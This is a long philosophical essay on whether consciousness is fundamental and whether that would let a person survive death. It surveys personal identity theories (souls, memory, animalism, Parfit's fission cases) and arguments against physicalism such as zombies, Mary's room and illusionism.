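# Whether consciousness is fundamental to the universe, and what that would mean for surviving death

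## The question, and what would count as surviving death

Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. Some philosophers reject it and hold that consciousness is fundamental, meaning that nothing more basic makes it up, explains it or grounds it. Some of them place this consciousness in particles, others in the universe as a whole, and others in a universal mind of which the physical world is only an appearance. The dispute is mainly about what the world consists of, but it also bears on death, because if brains do not make consciousness out of something else, consciousness might not end when a brain does.

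It is tempting to find a promise of survival in this. The reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness is fundamental.
2. So consciousness does not end when my body dies.
3. So I do not end when my body dies.

The second line follows from the first only if fundamental consciousness is also permanent. Something is fundamental if nothing further explains it, which leaves open how long it lasts. Physicists know of no parts inside an electron, yet when an electron meets a positron, both can disappear. Some theories do include the assumption that consciousness is permanent, so we can assume it for now.

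The move from the second line to the third has a bigger gap. Rice notes in *Death and Persistence* that the bits of matter that once made up Pythagoras now occupy other regions of the world, and perhaps make up other people. Nobody thinks this means Pythagoras still exists. A physicalist can consistently believe that the ultimate constituents of a human being will exist forever and that death is the end of the human being. If consciousness is one of those constituents, it too could continue after the person has ceased to exist. So the third line needs its own argument, which has to include an account of what a person is and what it takes for that person to exist at a later time.

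### Consciousness and its subject

The debate here is about phenomenal consciousness, which is experience as it is felt. "Consciousness" can also mean being awake, paying attention, or knowing things about oneself. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) gave the usual way of identifying phenomenal consciousness: an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like, for the organism itself, to be that organism.

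Most bats find their way by giving out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, from which their brains work out distance, size, shape, motion and texture. A scientist can learn how all of this works and still not know what it is like to be a bat. Imagining having webbed arms and bad eyesight and hanging upside down in an attic all day only gives a person an idea of what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel argued that this is because facts about experience belong to a point of view, while physical science makes progress by leaving particular points of view behind. He concluded that nobody yet has any conception of how physicalism might be true, but said it would be a mistake to infer that it is false. Other philosophers have argued that it is false.

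By "point of view", Nagel means a type that any sufficiently similar creature can take up, not something only one individual can occupy. This matters for death because even a complete description of what it is like to taste coffee would leave open who is tasting it. Talking about who is tasting it requires the further notion of a subject, meaning either the one who has an experience or the point of view from which someone has it.

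Philosophers dispute whether every experience needs a subject. On the traditional view, a pain has to be somebody's pain, just as a grin has to be somebody's grin. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, illustrates this by comparing an experience to the Cheshire Cat's grin, which stays in the air after the cat has gone. Against the traditional view, Madden describes what a person notices on sitting back with closed eyes, such as a hum of bodily sensation, a reddish-orange field, a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee. None of these seems to belong to anyone. This is a weak argument by itself, since experiences might have an owner that introspection does not reveal. A sceptic who denies that experiences need a subject must also claim that they have no hidden nature. But if the sceptic is right, the continuation of consciousness is not the same thing as the continuation of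 somebody.

Consciousness is fundamental in four families of theory. Dualists hold that minds or souls are a different kind of thing from bodies. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is fundamental and widespread, and they usually start from very small conscious things. Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the fundamental conscious thing and that individual minds derive from it. Idealists hold that all of reality is mental and that matter is how mind appears.

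Closer To Truth's *Life after Death*, an overview of what theories of consciousness imply for survival, rates survival as certain if dualism is true, almost certain if idealism is true and unlikely if panpsychism is true. The first rating is too generous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Afterlife* points out, a person who is not a physical thing might still depend on a body so closely that she comes into existence when it reaches a certain organisation and ceases to exist when that organisation breaks down. The second rating is odd because the overview adds that survival under idealism usually means something more like a drop returning to an ocean than the survival of one's present first-person awareness. Whether that counts as survival depends on what is required for a person to continue existing.

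### What would make a later being the same person

The question about death is whether the being who exists afterwards is the person who died or someone else who resembles her. Philosophers call this a question of numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing rather than being exactly alike. A Boston Review essay on survival uses the example of a house that burns down and is replaced by another built to the same plan. The new house is exactly like the old one, but it is a different house. Whether a person has changed is a separate question. When people say that an illness made someone "a different person", they mean that she has changed, which requires that she still exists.

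On the first view, a person is a soul, an immaterial thing that thinks and feels. Descartes held this view, and Rice describes the path from it to an afterlife as straightforward. The body decays but the soul does not, and because the person is the soul, the person survives. Richard Swinburne, a contemporary defender, supports the view with a story in which someone finds that he can no longer see through his eyes or move his limbs, and then discovers that he is seeing through another pair of eyes and moving another set of limbs. The story seems coherent. If it is, a person could part with his whole body, including his brain, so he cannot simply be that body. It is debatable how much a coherent story proves about what is possible, but this one helps explain why so many people find the idea of a soul natural.

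Critics of souls have objected that nobody could tell whether a soul was the same one as before. The philosopher William Hasker replies that this confuses how we find out who someone is with what makes her who she is, and he seems to be right. Cases in which the soul remains but nothing else does are a more serious problem. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a living man who has the soul Socrates once had but remembers nothing Socrates did or thought. Locke thought it plain that this man is no more Socrates than anyone else is.

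In *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz believed that no soul, not even an animal's, can entirely perish, just as other philosophers thought that atoms cannot. But he thought this permanence was not worth having without memory. He imagined a man who could become King of China at once, on the condition that he forget everything he had been, as if he were born anew. For practical purposes, this would be the same as if God annihilated the man and created a king in his place at the same instant, so the man would have no reason to want it.

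On Leibniz's own theory, the man's soul does reach the throne. But he argues that a lasting soul without memory gives a person nothing to look forward to, and that religion and morality require a soul that also remembers. Pasini, a commentator on Leibniz, notes that in the *Theodicy* of 1710 he distinguished the soul's indestructibility from immortality, which requires that the personality last as well. The three-line argument about fundamental consciousness, if it works at all, establishes only indestructibility.

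In a footnote to the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant described the reverse case. When an elastic ball strikes a similar ball in a straight line, it passes on its whole motion, and so its whole state, if one considers only position in space. Kant supposed a series of thinking substances that pass on their mental states in the same way. The first passes its thoughts, together with the consciousness of them, to the second, which passes these and its own to the third, and so on. The last substance would be conscious of the states of all the earlier ones as its own past, yet it would not have been the same person throughout.

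Kant used this possibility, without claiming that it happens, to challenge a proof that the soul is a lasting thing. The proof began from the fact that each of us is aware of being the same at different times, and his footnote is meant to show that this awareness could be just as it is with no lasting thing behind it. Some defenders of the soul reply that we could not hear Big Ben strike three times unless a single self heard all three strokes. This does not seem to answer Kant's case, in which the last substance inherits the experience of the first two strokes and has every impression of having heard them. A better reply is that bodies too could be swapped for exact duplicates from moment to moment without anyone noticing, and nobody stops believing in lasting bodies because of it. This reply makes belief in lasting souls no worse off than belief in lasting bodies, but it does not restore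 the proof. It also means that a person's strong sense of having been here all along is poor evidence that some permanent subject underlies it.

If a soul without memories is not enough, perhaps memories are what count, but memory alone is not enough either. Locke's best-known case supports the memory view. A prince's mind, with all its memories, enters a cobbler's body. The person who wakes up remembers the palace and has the prince's character, and most readers agree with Locke that he is the prince. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates the classic objection with a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. As an old woman she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. If remembering makes them the same person, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, so the student must also be the old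 woman. But the old woman remembers nothing of being the student, so by the same test they are different people. The memory test also implies that nobody exists during dreamless sleep, since no one can remember anything from it.

Later philosophers repaired the theory by distinguishing psychological connection from psychological continuity. A future being is psychologically connected with a person now if that being's mental states are caused in the right way, and in large part, by the person's present ones. Memories are connections of this kind, and so are beliefs, intentions and character traits, which persist overnight. Psychological continuity is a chain of such connections, so the old woman is continuous with the student through the lawyer. Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have accepted some version of this view. It does not need a soul,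 and it makes life after death fairly easy to describe, because God or a sufficiently good machine would only have to ensure that the psychology continued. Its weakness is that whatever can make one successor can make two, which is the problem raised by the fission case below.

Besides memory and character, another mental thread is the flow of experience from one moment to the next. Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self*, argues that this flow is what keeps a person in existence. As long as it continues, it is easy to imagine surviving even the most drastic change to one's psychology. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, start from a puzzle that Bernard Williams devised. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and that before he starts he will replace all your memories with another person's. Learning that you will lose your memories does not make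 the prospect less frightening, and may well make it more so. The fear makes sense if you expect your stream of experience to continue into the pain, whatever has happened to your memories. This also casts some doubt on Leibniz's example, because a man with no reason to look forward to being a forgetful King of China might still have reason to dread being a forgetful prisoner there.

The difficulty for Dainton is that the stream of consciousness stops in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthetic, and people wake up from both. The usual answer is that the capacity for consciousness continues when the experience does not. This is reasonable, but it changes the view, because nobody feels a capacity. Its defenders now have to explain what has the capacity and what would make a later capacity the same one, which becomes very hard after a death. Gottlieb (2021) adds in *Persistence Without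 Personhood* that being a subject of experience is not enough for being a person, so an unbroken stream does not guarantee that one survives as the same person. On the most permissive version of the stream view, one could survive as nothing more than a few bodily feelings.

Animalists think that each of us is a biological organism, so they reject the search for a mental thread. Most of them think an organism persists through a bodily kind of continuity that has nothing to do with psychology. One argument for animalism is that a human animal with a working brain is sitting in the reader's chair and seems to be thinking. If the reader is something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how either could know which one it was. The view also fits the belief that each of us was once a foetus, even though no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week-old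 foetus. In every actual case where people judge that someone has survived or died, an organism has survived or died.

The strongest objection to animalism comes from brain transplants. If surgeons move a woman's brain into another body, the person who wakes up will have her memories and her plans, and most people feel that she has gone with her brain. Animalists say that moving a brain, like moving a liver, only transfers an organ from one animal to another, so the woman stays behind without a brain. They generally admit that this is hard to believe but think the alternatives are worse. Their view does not quite rule out an afterlife, but it makes it hard to see how one could happen. Peter van Inwagen, a materialist who believes in the resurrection, imagines monks who own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They say that it burned in the year 457 and that God recreated it in 458.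 Van Inwagen replies that God could have made a perfect copy, but that the copy would not be the thing Augustine wrote on. To avoid the same result for people, he suggested that God might secretly remove each body, or only the brain, at the moment of death and leave a replica to rot. He offered this to show that resurrection is possible for a material being, and it does show something like that, although the scenario is very implausible.

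### Fission, and whether identity is what matters

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discusses a case that he credits to David Wiggins. Suppose that a patient survives the transplant of his whole brain into a new body. People have also survived the destruction of half of their brains, so it seems to follow that a patient could survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. Now suppose that the surgeons instead put each half into a different body, and both operations succeed. Two people wake up, each with the patient's character and each seeming to remember his life. The question is what has happened to the patient.

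Parfit considers three answers and raises an objection to each. The first is that the patient does not survive. But he would have survived if only one half had, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second is that he survives as one of the two. But the halves are assumed to be exactly alike, so nothing could make him one and not the other. The third is that he survives as both. He would then be one person while they are two, and they might go on to live at opposite ends of the earth. Parfit also imagines the two of them duelling, in which case the original patient would have to count as a third combatant, fighting for both sides at once.

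The third answer is less silly than it sounds. Surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the bridge between the brain's two hemispheres, and tests on these patients suggest two separate streams of experience. Parfit's *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* describes a simplified version of these tests, in which a patient stares at the middle of a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Asked how many colours he can see, he writes "Only one" with both hands. Asked which, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit thinks the patient is one person with two streams. But he finds it intolerable to deny that there are two people when the streams are in separate bodies with no prospect of rejoining.

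So fission is a problem for the stream view as well as for psychological continuity, because a stream that divides continues without a break into both branches. It is also a problem for lasting subjects, though a less decisive one. Parfit calls the view that a person's experiences are united by a single persisting subject who has them all the Ego Theory. In the screen experiment, this cannot explain why there are two separate groups of experiences, since the same person has both. The Ego Theorist has to say that the one person contains two subjects, and Parfit wonders why anyone should then go on believing in subjects. He calls this a strong argument but not a refutation. His own alternative, the Bundle Theory, is that a life is a long series of experiences connected by causes, with no separate subject that has them.

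Philosophers who want to keep psychological continuity as the test of identity have two main responses to fission. David Lewis held that if fission lies ahead, two people were there all along, sharing a body and its thoughts, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The more common proposal is to add a rule against branching: a future being is you only if that being alone is psychologically continuous with you. This avoids making one person identical to two, but the result is strange. An essay in Boston Review describes a patient who could bribe the nurse to drop one of the hemispheres on the floor. Under the rule, he survives if he pays the bribe and otherwise ceases to exist while two people carry on his life, yet hardly anyone would think the bribe worth paying.

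Parfit concludes that identity was never what mattered. The patient's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and the only difference is that it holds with two people instead of one. Someone who feared the operation as he fears death would be like a man who hears of a drug that doubles his years of life and regards taking it as dying. With the operation, the extra years run side by side. Identity can hold only between one thing and one thing, but what we care about in survival need not have that limit. Parfit cared little about which words described the outcome. In the 1971 paper he was willing to say that the patient survives as two people without being either of them. In the later one he says that the patient ceases to exist, but in a way that is about as good as ordinary survival.

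In *What Matters in Survival*, Uzquiano separates this from another of Parfit's theses, that identity can be indeterminate. The example supporting this second thesis is a series of operations that replace more and more of a person's cells with exact duplicates, from one or two per cent to all of them. If "Will it be me?" must always have a definite answer, somewhere in the series a few cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could discover where. Parfit compares the question with asking whether a club that starts meeting again after some years, with the same name and rules, is the same club or a new one just like it. Someone could know every fact about the meetings, with no further question left to answer.

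The fission case shows, as a matter of logic, that psychological continuity and identity are different relations. Parfit's further claim that identity does not matter rests on the judgement that a double success cannot be a failure, and on there being no hidden fact about where the patient went. Someone who believes in souls can say that the patient's soul went left, or right, or nowhere, and that this makes all the difference to the patient even if no one can find out which. Parfit admits that he cannot disprove this kind of belief and can only make it look implausible. Animalists reject the first step of his argument because they think the patient never left his old body. Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, defend the importance of identity directly. Parfit said that his view made his own death seem less bad to him, but whether it should console anyone else is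 a separate question.

### Three questions for every theory

Even for readers who reject Parfit's conclusion, the cases establish that several things which go together in ordinary life can occur without one another. It is better to ask about each separately, because "Is there life after death?" covers all of them at once, and a theory on which consciousness is fundamental can seem to answer it by supplying only one.

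1. Does consciousness continue? A yes requires only that there be experience after the death, with some connection to the person who died. If that is all there is, and the person has ceased to exist, the survival is impersonal.
2. Does the same subject continue? A yes requires that whoever has the later experiences also had the earlier ones, whether that is a soul, a stream of consciousness or a living animal. Leibniz's king passes this test, if Leibniz was right about souls, and the last of Kant's substances fails it.
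3. Do memory and character continue? Here the king fails and Kant's last substance passes, while Parfit's patient passes twice over.

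## The hard problem and the case against physicalism

Nagel argued that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true. The Australian philosophers Frank Jackson and David Chalmers went further and argued that it is false. Many philosophers who think that consciousness is fundamental rely on some version of their arguments, which concern the limits of physical explanation.

### Explaining functions and explaining experience

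Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems include explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, integrates information, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. He called them easy, though he expected them to take a century or two to solve, because each concerns a function, meaning any causal role in producing behaviour, and a function can be explained by describing a mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained the gene this way, by finding that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted this but still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

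The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies physical processes at all. Suppose that scientists have worked out how the brain distinguishes red from green and how a speaker comes to say "red". A person who understands all of this can still ask why any of it feels like something. Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap in 1983. David Chalmers gives the example of Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain how the brain binds an object's colour and shape together, but not why an experience should accompany the binding. Chalmers thinks the same question would arise for any mechanism, including a quantum one, because one can derive only more structure and dynamics from structure and dynamics.

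An obvious objection is that vitalists said the same about life. They thought that no physical account could explain living things without a vital spirit, and they were wrong. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, and that the doubt went away once biologists found mechanisms that did. He grants that mechanisms perform all the functions associated with experience, but thinks this leaves experience itself unexplained. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this reply merely repeated the claim in dispute, since a stubborn vitalist could also have granted the functions and insisted that life itself was something more. But the cases do seem to differ, because vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain what organisms do and could drop it when something else explained that, whereas nobody introduced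 pain as a hypothesis. The parallel works only if pain involves nothing beyond the functions, as Dennett believed.

Philip Goff, a British panpsychist, makes a similar argument in *On the Mind-Body Problem* (Goff and Sobrado, 2026). Once you understand how water molecules lock into a lattice, you no longer wonder why ice is rigid, but you can understand how neurons fire and still wonder why their firing amounts to a feeling. Goff thinks this is because physical science explains the behaviour of things by the behaviour of their parts, all the way down to particles, whose mass consists in resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. He compares physics to playing chess without caring what the pieces are made of. If a feeling is more than a form of behaviour, this kind of explanation will leave something out.

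A physicalist can accept the explanatory gap. Levine's point was about what we can understand, and a gap in our understanding could come from us. Concluding from the gap that physicalism is false requires a further argument.

### The zombie argument

A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It winces when you stick a pin in it and complains about the pain, but there is nothing it is like to be it. In Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, P stands for all the microphysical truths about the universe, and Q for some truth about experience, for instance that someone is conscious. The simple version of the argument is:

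1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P and not-Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Premise 3 is the least controversial. If the physical facts fix all the others, no world could match ours physically and differ from it in consciousness. Saul Kripke, whose work on necessity informs much of this debate, argued that if a world of zombies is possible, then God still had work to do after settling the physical facts to make us conscious.

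In premise 1, something is "conceivable" if even an ideal reasoner could not rule it out by thought alone. The definition has to be this strict because people can seem to conceive of impossible things. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. People can easily suppose that it is true or that it is false, but one of these is impossible.

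A physicalist can suggest that the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction that nobody has spotted yet. Chalmers answers that a contradiction would require a link in meaning between physical words and words for experience. Physical words concern structure and dynamics, so the only plausible link is that "pain" just means a state with a certain function, such as making the body withdraw from damage. Analytic functionalists believe this, but most philosophers do not, because a person who wonders whether a robot that withdraws from damage really feels anything does not seem to be confused about what "pain" means.

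Zombies would also insist that they are conscious, in the same words and apparently for the same reasons as everyone else, which is odd. If my zombie twin is wrong about this, it is unclear how I know that I am right. Chalmers grants that this is strange but denies that it is contradictory, and he adds that the argument works without zombies. It is enough to conceive of a physical duplicate of you who, for one moment, experiences a slightly different shade in one spot in the background of the visual field. This removes most of the strangeness, but the duplicate would still describe the shade in exactly your words.

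### From conceivable to possible

Premise 2 has attracted the most objections, and the best known draws an analogy with water. Water is H2O, and if Kripke is right, it could not have been anything else. But nobody could have worked this out by thought alone, so it was conceivable that water is not H2O, even though that is impossible. Philosophers call identities like this a posteriori, meaning that we can discover them only by investigation. Perhaps the identity between pain and some brain process is another. If so, zombies would also be conceivable but impossible.

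Chalmers replies that people who imagine that water is not H2O are imagining something possible, such as a planet whose rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Because our own water is H2O, we should describe this as a planet without water. But we can also consider it as a hypothesis about our own planet. If chemists discovered tomorrow that our rivers had contained XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. So the person who conceived of water that is not H2O found a real possibility but described it wrongly. Chalmers thinks that all the standard examples work like this, and that whatever is ideally conceivable corresponds to some possible world, as long as we consider that world as a hypothesis about our own.

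The physicalist now has to say that people who imagine zombies have also found a real possibility and misdescribed it. They probably haven't confused consciousness with something that only resembles it, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can resemble water without being water. But they may have misdescribed the physics. Physicists identify mass by what it does, so in the imagined world something other than mass might be doing what mass does. The imagined beings would then have the same structure as us but be made of something different, and what we are made of might guarantee consciousness. This is Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does and that what matter is in itself underlies or constitutes consciousness.

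Chalmers therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true, which is weaker than the conclusion of the simple argument. He allows that Russellian monism may count as a form of physicalism, although many physicalists would not want it. In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter argues that anyone who rejects ordinary physicalism on these grounds should reject Russellian monism on similar grounds and become a dualist.

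Many physicalists now answer premise 2 with a theory about concepts. They say we can think about the same brain process in two ways, as a scientist does or as a person thinks of her own pain while she is having it, perhaps by using the pain itself as a sample. Because neither concept contains the other, we cannot reason from one to the other, so zombies will be conceivable even if the pain is the brain process. Chalmers replies with a dilemma about whether zombies would have these concepts too. If they would, the concepts cannot explain what is distinctive about our situation, since we know what pain is like and zombies do not. If they might not, the physical facts leave open whether we have the concepts, so there is now a gap between the physical facts and the concepts. Physicalists tend to answer that zombies would have the concepts and would be puzzled in the same way we are, and that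 only someone who already rejects physicalism will insist that our puzzlement is about something more.

The zombie argument has a mirror image, which Brown develops from the work of several philosophers in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*. It seems conceivable that a purely physical duplicate of me, with nothing added, has experiences just like mine. If such a duplicate is possible, physical facts can be enough for experience, and zombies are impossible. Both seem conceivable, but they cannot both be possible. So either one of them is not conceivable in the strict sense, or conceivability is a worse guide to possibility than Chalmers thinks. In either case, how easily people imagine zombies is weaker evidence that zombies are possible than it first appears.

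### Mary and the colour red

Jackson's 1982 argument is about knowledge. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. When she leaves, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
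3. So some facts are not physical facts, and physicalism is false.

A few philosophers, including Dennett, reject the first two premises together. They say we have no idea what knowing every physical fact would involve, and that if Mary did know them all, seeing red might not surprise her. Most people find this hard to accept. Critics of the argument more often accept that something happens to Mary when she sees red but deny that she learns a new fact.

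According to the ability hypothesis, which David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow defended, Mary gains only know-how when she first sees red. She can now recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, much as someone who has read every book about cycling gains something when she first stays upright on a bicycle. Mary does gain these abilities, but knowing what an experience is like does not seem to consist in them. People can see far more shades than they can later recognise, and someone looking at a shade she could not pick out or picture a minute later still knows what it is like to see it while she is looking. Mary also seems to learn something about other people, because she can now think "so this is what they were seeing all along", and that thought is either true or false.

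According to the theory of special concepts, Mary instead learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Venus is visible in the evening and then learns that the evening star is too. The usual reply is that this person also learns a further fact, for instance that Venus is what she has been calling the evening star. If Mary's new concept likewise picks out the experience of red through a quality she had not met before, she seems to have learned about that quality, and the argument can be repeated for it.

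Jackson gave up the argument around the turn of the century. In 1982 he had thought that the felt qualities of experience are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects on the physical world. He came to find this impossible to believe. If the quality of red has no effects, it plays no part in making Mary gasp or say that she has learned something, so it is a mystery why her saying so should be evidence for it. He later held that an experience of red represents things as being a certain way. As Sobrado summarises it, once the colour has been represented to someone there is no "special redness" left over. Jackson's reason for changing his mind is a good one. It counts against any theory on which experience depends on the physical world without affecting it, though not against a dualist who thinks that minds move bodies, or against a Russellian monist.

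### Denying that there is anything to explain

Both arguments assume that phenomenal consciousness exists, and Chalmers notes that the zombie argument, fully spelled out, includes this as a premise. Illusionists reject that premise. Keith Frankish, who gave illusionism its current name, holds that brains detect, evaluate and react to things, and also misrepresent some of their own states as having private, indescribable qualities. He argues that no such qualities exist and that we need to explain why people are so sure they do. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, called the hard problem a "chimera". He wanted researchers to ask what happens after some content reaches consciousness, and he expected the answers to explain how the brain produces the convictions that mislead us.

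The natural objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so if it seems to me that I am in pain, I am already suffering. Illusionists answer that "seeming" means only that I judge, or am disposed to judge, that I am having an experience with a certain quality, which is possible without feeling anything. This answer is consistent but very hard to believe. The cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, asks what first-person reports would be evidence of if Dennett were right, and says that someone who is argued out of "the feeling of being there" has suffered a peculiar kind of defeat.

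Illusionists have some support from psychology. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, reports experiments in which people's intuitions about consciousness shift with the scenario. In some scenarios, they treat it as something physical that would show up in the brain. She also links the intuitions behind the hard problem to general psychological biases and concludes that we should not trust those intuitions. This is a good reason to put less weight on the feeling that mind and matter must be different, but it is a weaker reply to someone who asks for an explanation of an experience itself, such as a toothache.

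If illusionism is right, there is nothing to a mind beyond what its states do, so no further ingredient could outlast the brain. A person's memory and character might still continue if something else performed the same functions.

### Goff and Veit

In February 2026 Walter Veit, a philosopher of science at the University of Reading, published an essay arguing against Goff that science can explain consciousness. Goff replied in the comments, and the two debated for five days. In December, Veit (2026) looked back on the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* and thought that neither had clearly won.

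Goff's opening question was a variant of Mary. He claimed that a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red, and asked whether third-person science therefore misses a fact about the experience. Veit replied that she could learn something about it. He said she would surely know more than a blind person who had read none of the research, just as scientists who study bats have a better idea than most of us of what it is like to be one. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, but asked again whether she would know the quality of red. Goff was more convincing on this point, because a Braille text can describe how colours resemble and differ from one another, but it is doubtful that it can convey the look of red.

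Veit's stronger argument is a dilemma. Goff says that physical science never reveals the intrinsic nature of anything. If so, Veit argues, then science does not really explain rivers or digestion either, and consciousness is no special case. If science does sometimes reveal what things fundamentally are, then it might do so for consciousness. Goff could accept the first option, since he already thinks that physics does not describe what matter is in itself. He would add that we only wanted to know how digestion works, whereas with pain we were asking about the feeling itself. Veit would say that this is Goff's mistake. Veit believes that animals evolved consciousness to help them navigate difficult trade-offs, and that asking why pain feels bad is ultimately asking how feeling bad helped them survive. One reply in the same discussion was that this gives the history of pain but takes the feeling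 itself for granted.

Veit (2026) had been harsher a month earlier in *Is consciousness everywhere?*, which compared panpsychism with creationism because both treat unfinished science as failed science. He added that nobody should have expected scientists to finish explaining consciousness in fifty years. He is right that a lack of success so far proves little, and Goff does sometimes argue from it, as when he says that decades of work have not explained a single experience. But Goff's main argument is about the kind of explanation that physical science gives, and more time would not affect it. The comparison with creationism also seems unfair in one respect, because creationists deny results in biology, while Goff denies none in neuroscience. Veit would call Goff's denying none a weakness. He tells a story in which Goff invites Dennett to keep all his explanations and merely add an intrinsic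 nature to them. Dennett says that this sounds attractive "because there's no work to do!" after he asks about grant money and hears that there is quite a lot.

### Where opinion and the science stand

The best figures on what philosophers think come from a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, which Bourget and Chalmers describe in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52 per cent accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind, 32 per cent accept or lean towards non-physicalism, and about 17 per cent gave some other answer. On a separate question about theories of consciousness, 33 per cent favoured functionalism, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). Another 22 per cent favoured dualism, and 13 per cent the identity theory,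 on which experiences are brain states. Less than 8 per cent favoured panpsychism, and less than 5 per cent eliminativism, which denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. In his blog post *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), Goff said he had hoped that physicalism would fall below half, but took comfort that panpsychism had not been an option in the 2009 survey.

Physicalism is the leading view among philosophers, but not by enough to treat it as settled, and most who reject it are dualists. The science has not settled the matter either. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a sense that their field has reached an "uneasy stasis". They cite a review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and an analysis of experiments on the leading theories, of which only 15 per cent challenged a theory and 7 per cent tested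 more than one. They expect progress, partly from collaborations in which rival theorists agree in advance on what would count against their theories. Two senior neuroscientists, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, are less patient. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that they argued in the journal *Neuron* in October 2026 that the grand theories have not proved their worth.

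None of this strongly favours either side of the philosophical dispute. A physicalist can say that the field is young, while Chalmers and Goff can say that even a theory that prevailed over its 200 rivals would only identify which brain processes go with which experiences.

### A body without a mind, and a mind without a body

If the zombie argument works, there could be a zombie, which is a body without a mind. It does not follow that there could be a mind without a body, which is what a person would have to be to survive death without a body.

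René Descartes argued directly for the case that matters here. In the *Meditations* of 1641 he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of myself as a thinking thing that exists without a body.
2. God could bring about whatever I can clearly and distinctly conceive.
3. So I could exist without my body.
4. Nothing could exist without itself, so I am not my body.

Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read Descartes' *Meditations* before it was published, objected with an example about a triangle. A man may understand clearly that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras' theorem. He thinks he can conceive of a right-angled triangle for which the theorem fails, but not even God could make one. Perhaps Descartes likewise knew himself clearly as a thinking thing and failed to notice that he was also, necessarily, a body. Descartes answered that he conceived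 of the mind as a complete thing, whereas the man's conception of the triangle leaves something out. But it is hard to tell by introspection whether one's conception of oneself is complete. The doctoral thesis *On the Hard Problem of Consciousness* criticizes Descartes, Kripke and Jackson for this type of fault, treating as conceivable some things that may not be.

Chalmers's way of dealing with the water example does not save Descartes's argument. It worked for pain because anything that feels like pain is pain, but someone could feel like me without being me. The last of Kant's series of thinking substances seems to itself to have lived all the lives in the series, but it has not. So when I imagine floating free of my body, with my memories and my sense of being myself, I may be imagining a different being who has them. If I am an animal, I am imagining a different being. As Chalmers points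 out, physicalism about our world is also compatible with non-physical minds in other possible worlds, so the mere possibility of a bodiless mind would not refute it.

Even if Descartes's argument succeeds, it establishes only that he could exist without his body, not that he will. According to the title page of the first edition of the Meditations, the book proved that the soul is immortal. But Descartes had admitted in a letter to Marin Mersenne in December 1640 that he could not prove that God would not annihilate the soul. He claimed only to have shown that the soul is by nature distinct from the body, and this claim replaced immortality on the title page of the second edition.

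### Irreducible without being separable

Chalmers's own theory is the clearest example of how consciousness could be fundamental and still end when the brain does. He proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. He compares this to the nineteenth century, when physicists found that they could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to their list of basic things. Because a basic feature needs basic laws, he also adds psychophysical laws, which specify what experience goes with what physical process. He calls the theory naturalistic dualism and says there is nothing particularly spiritual about it.

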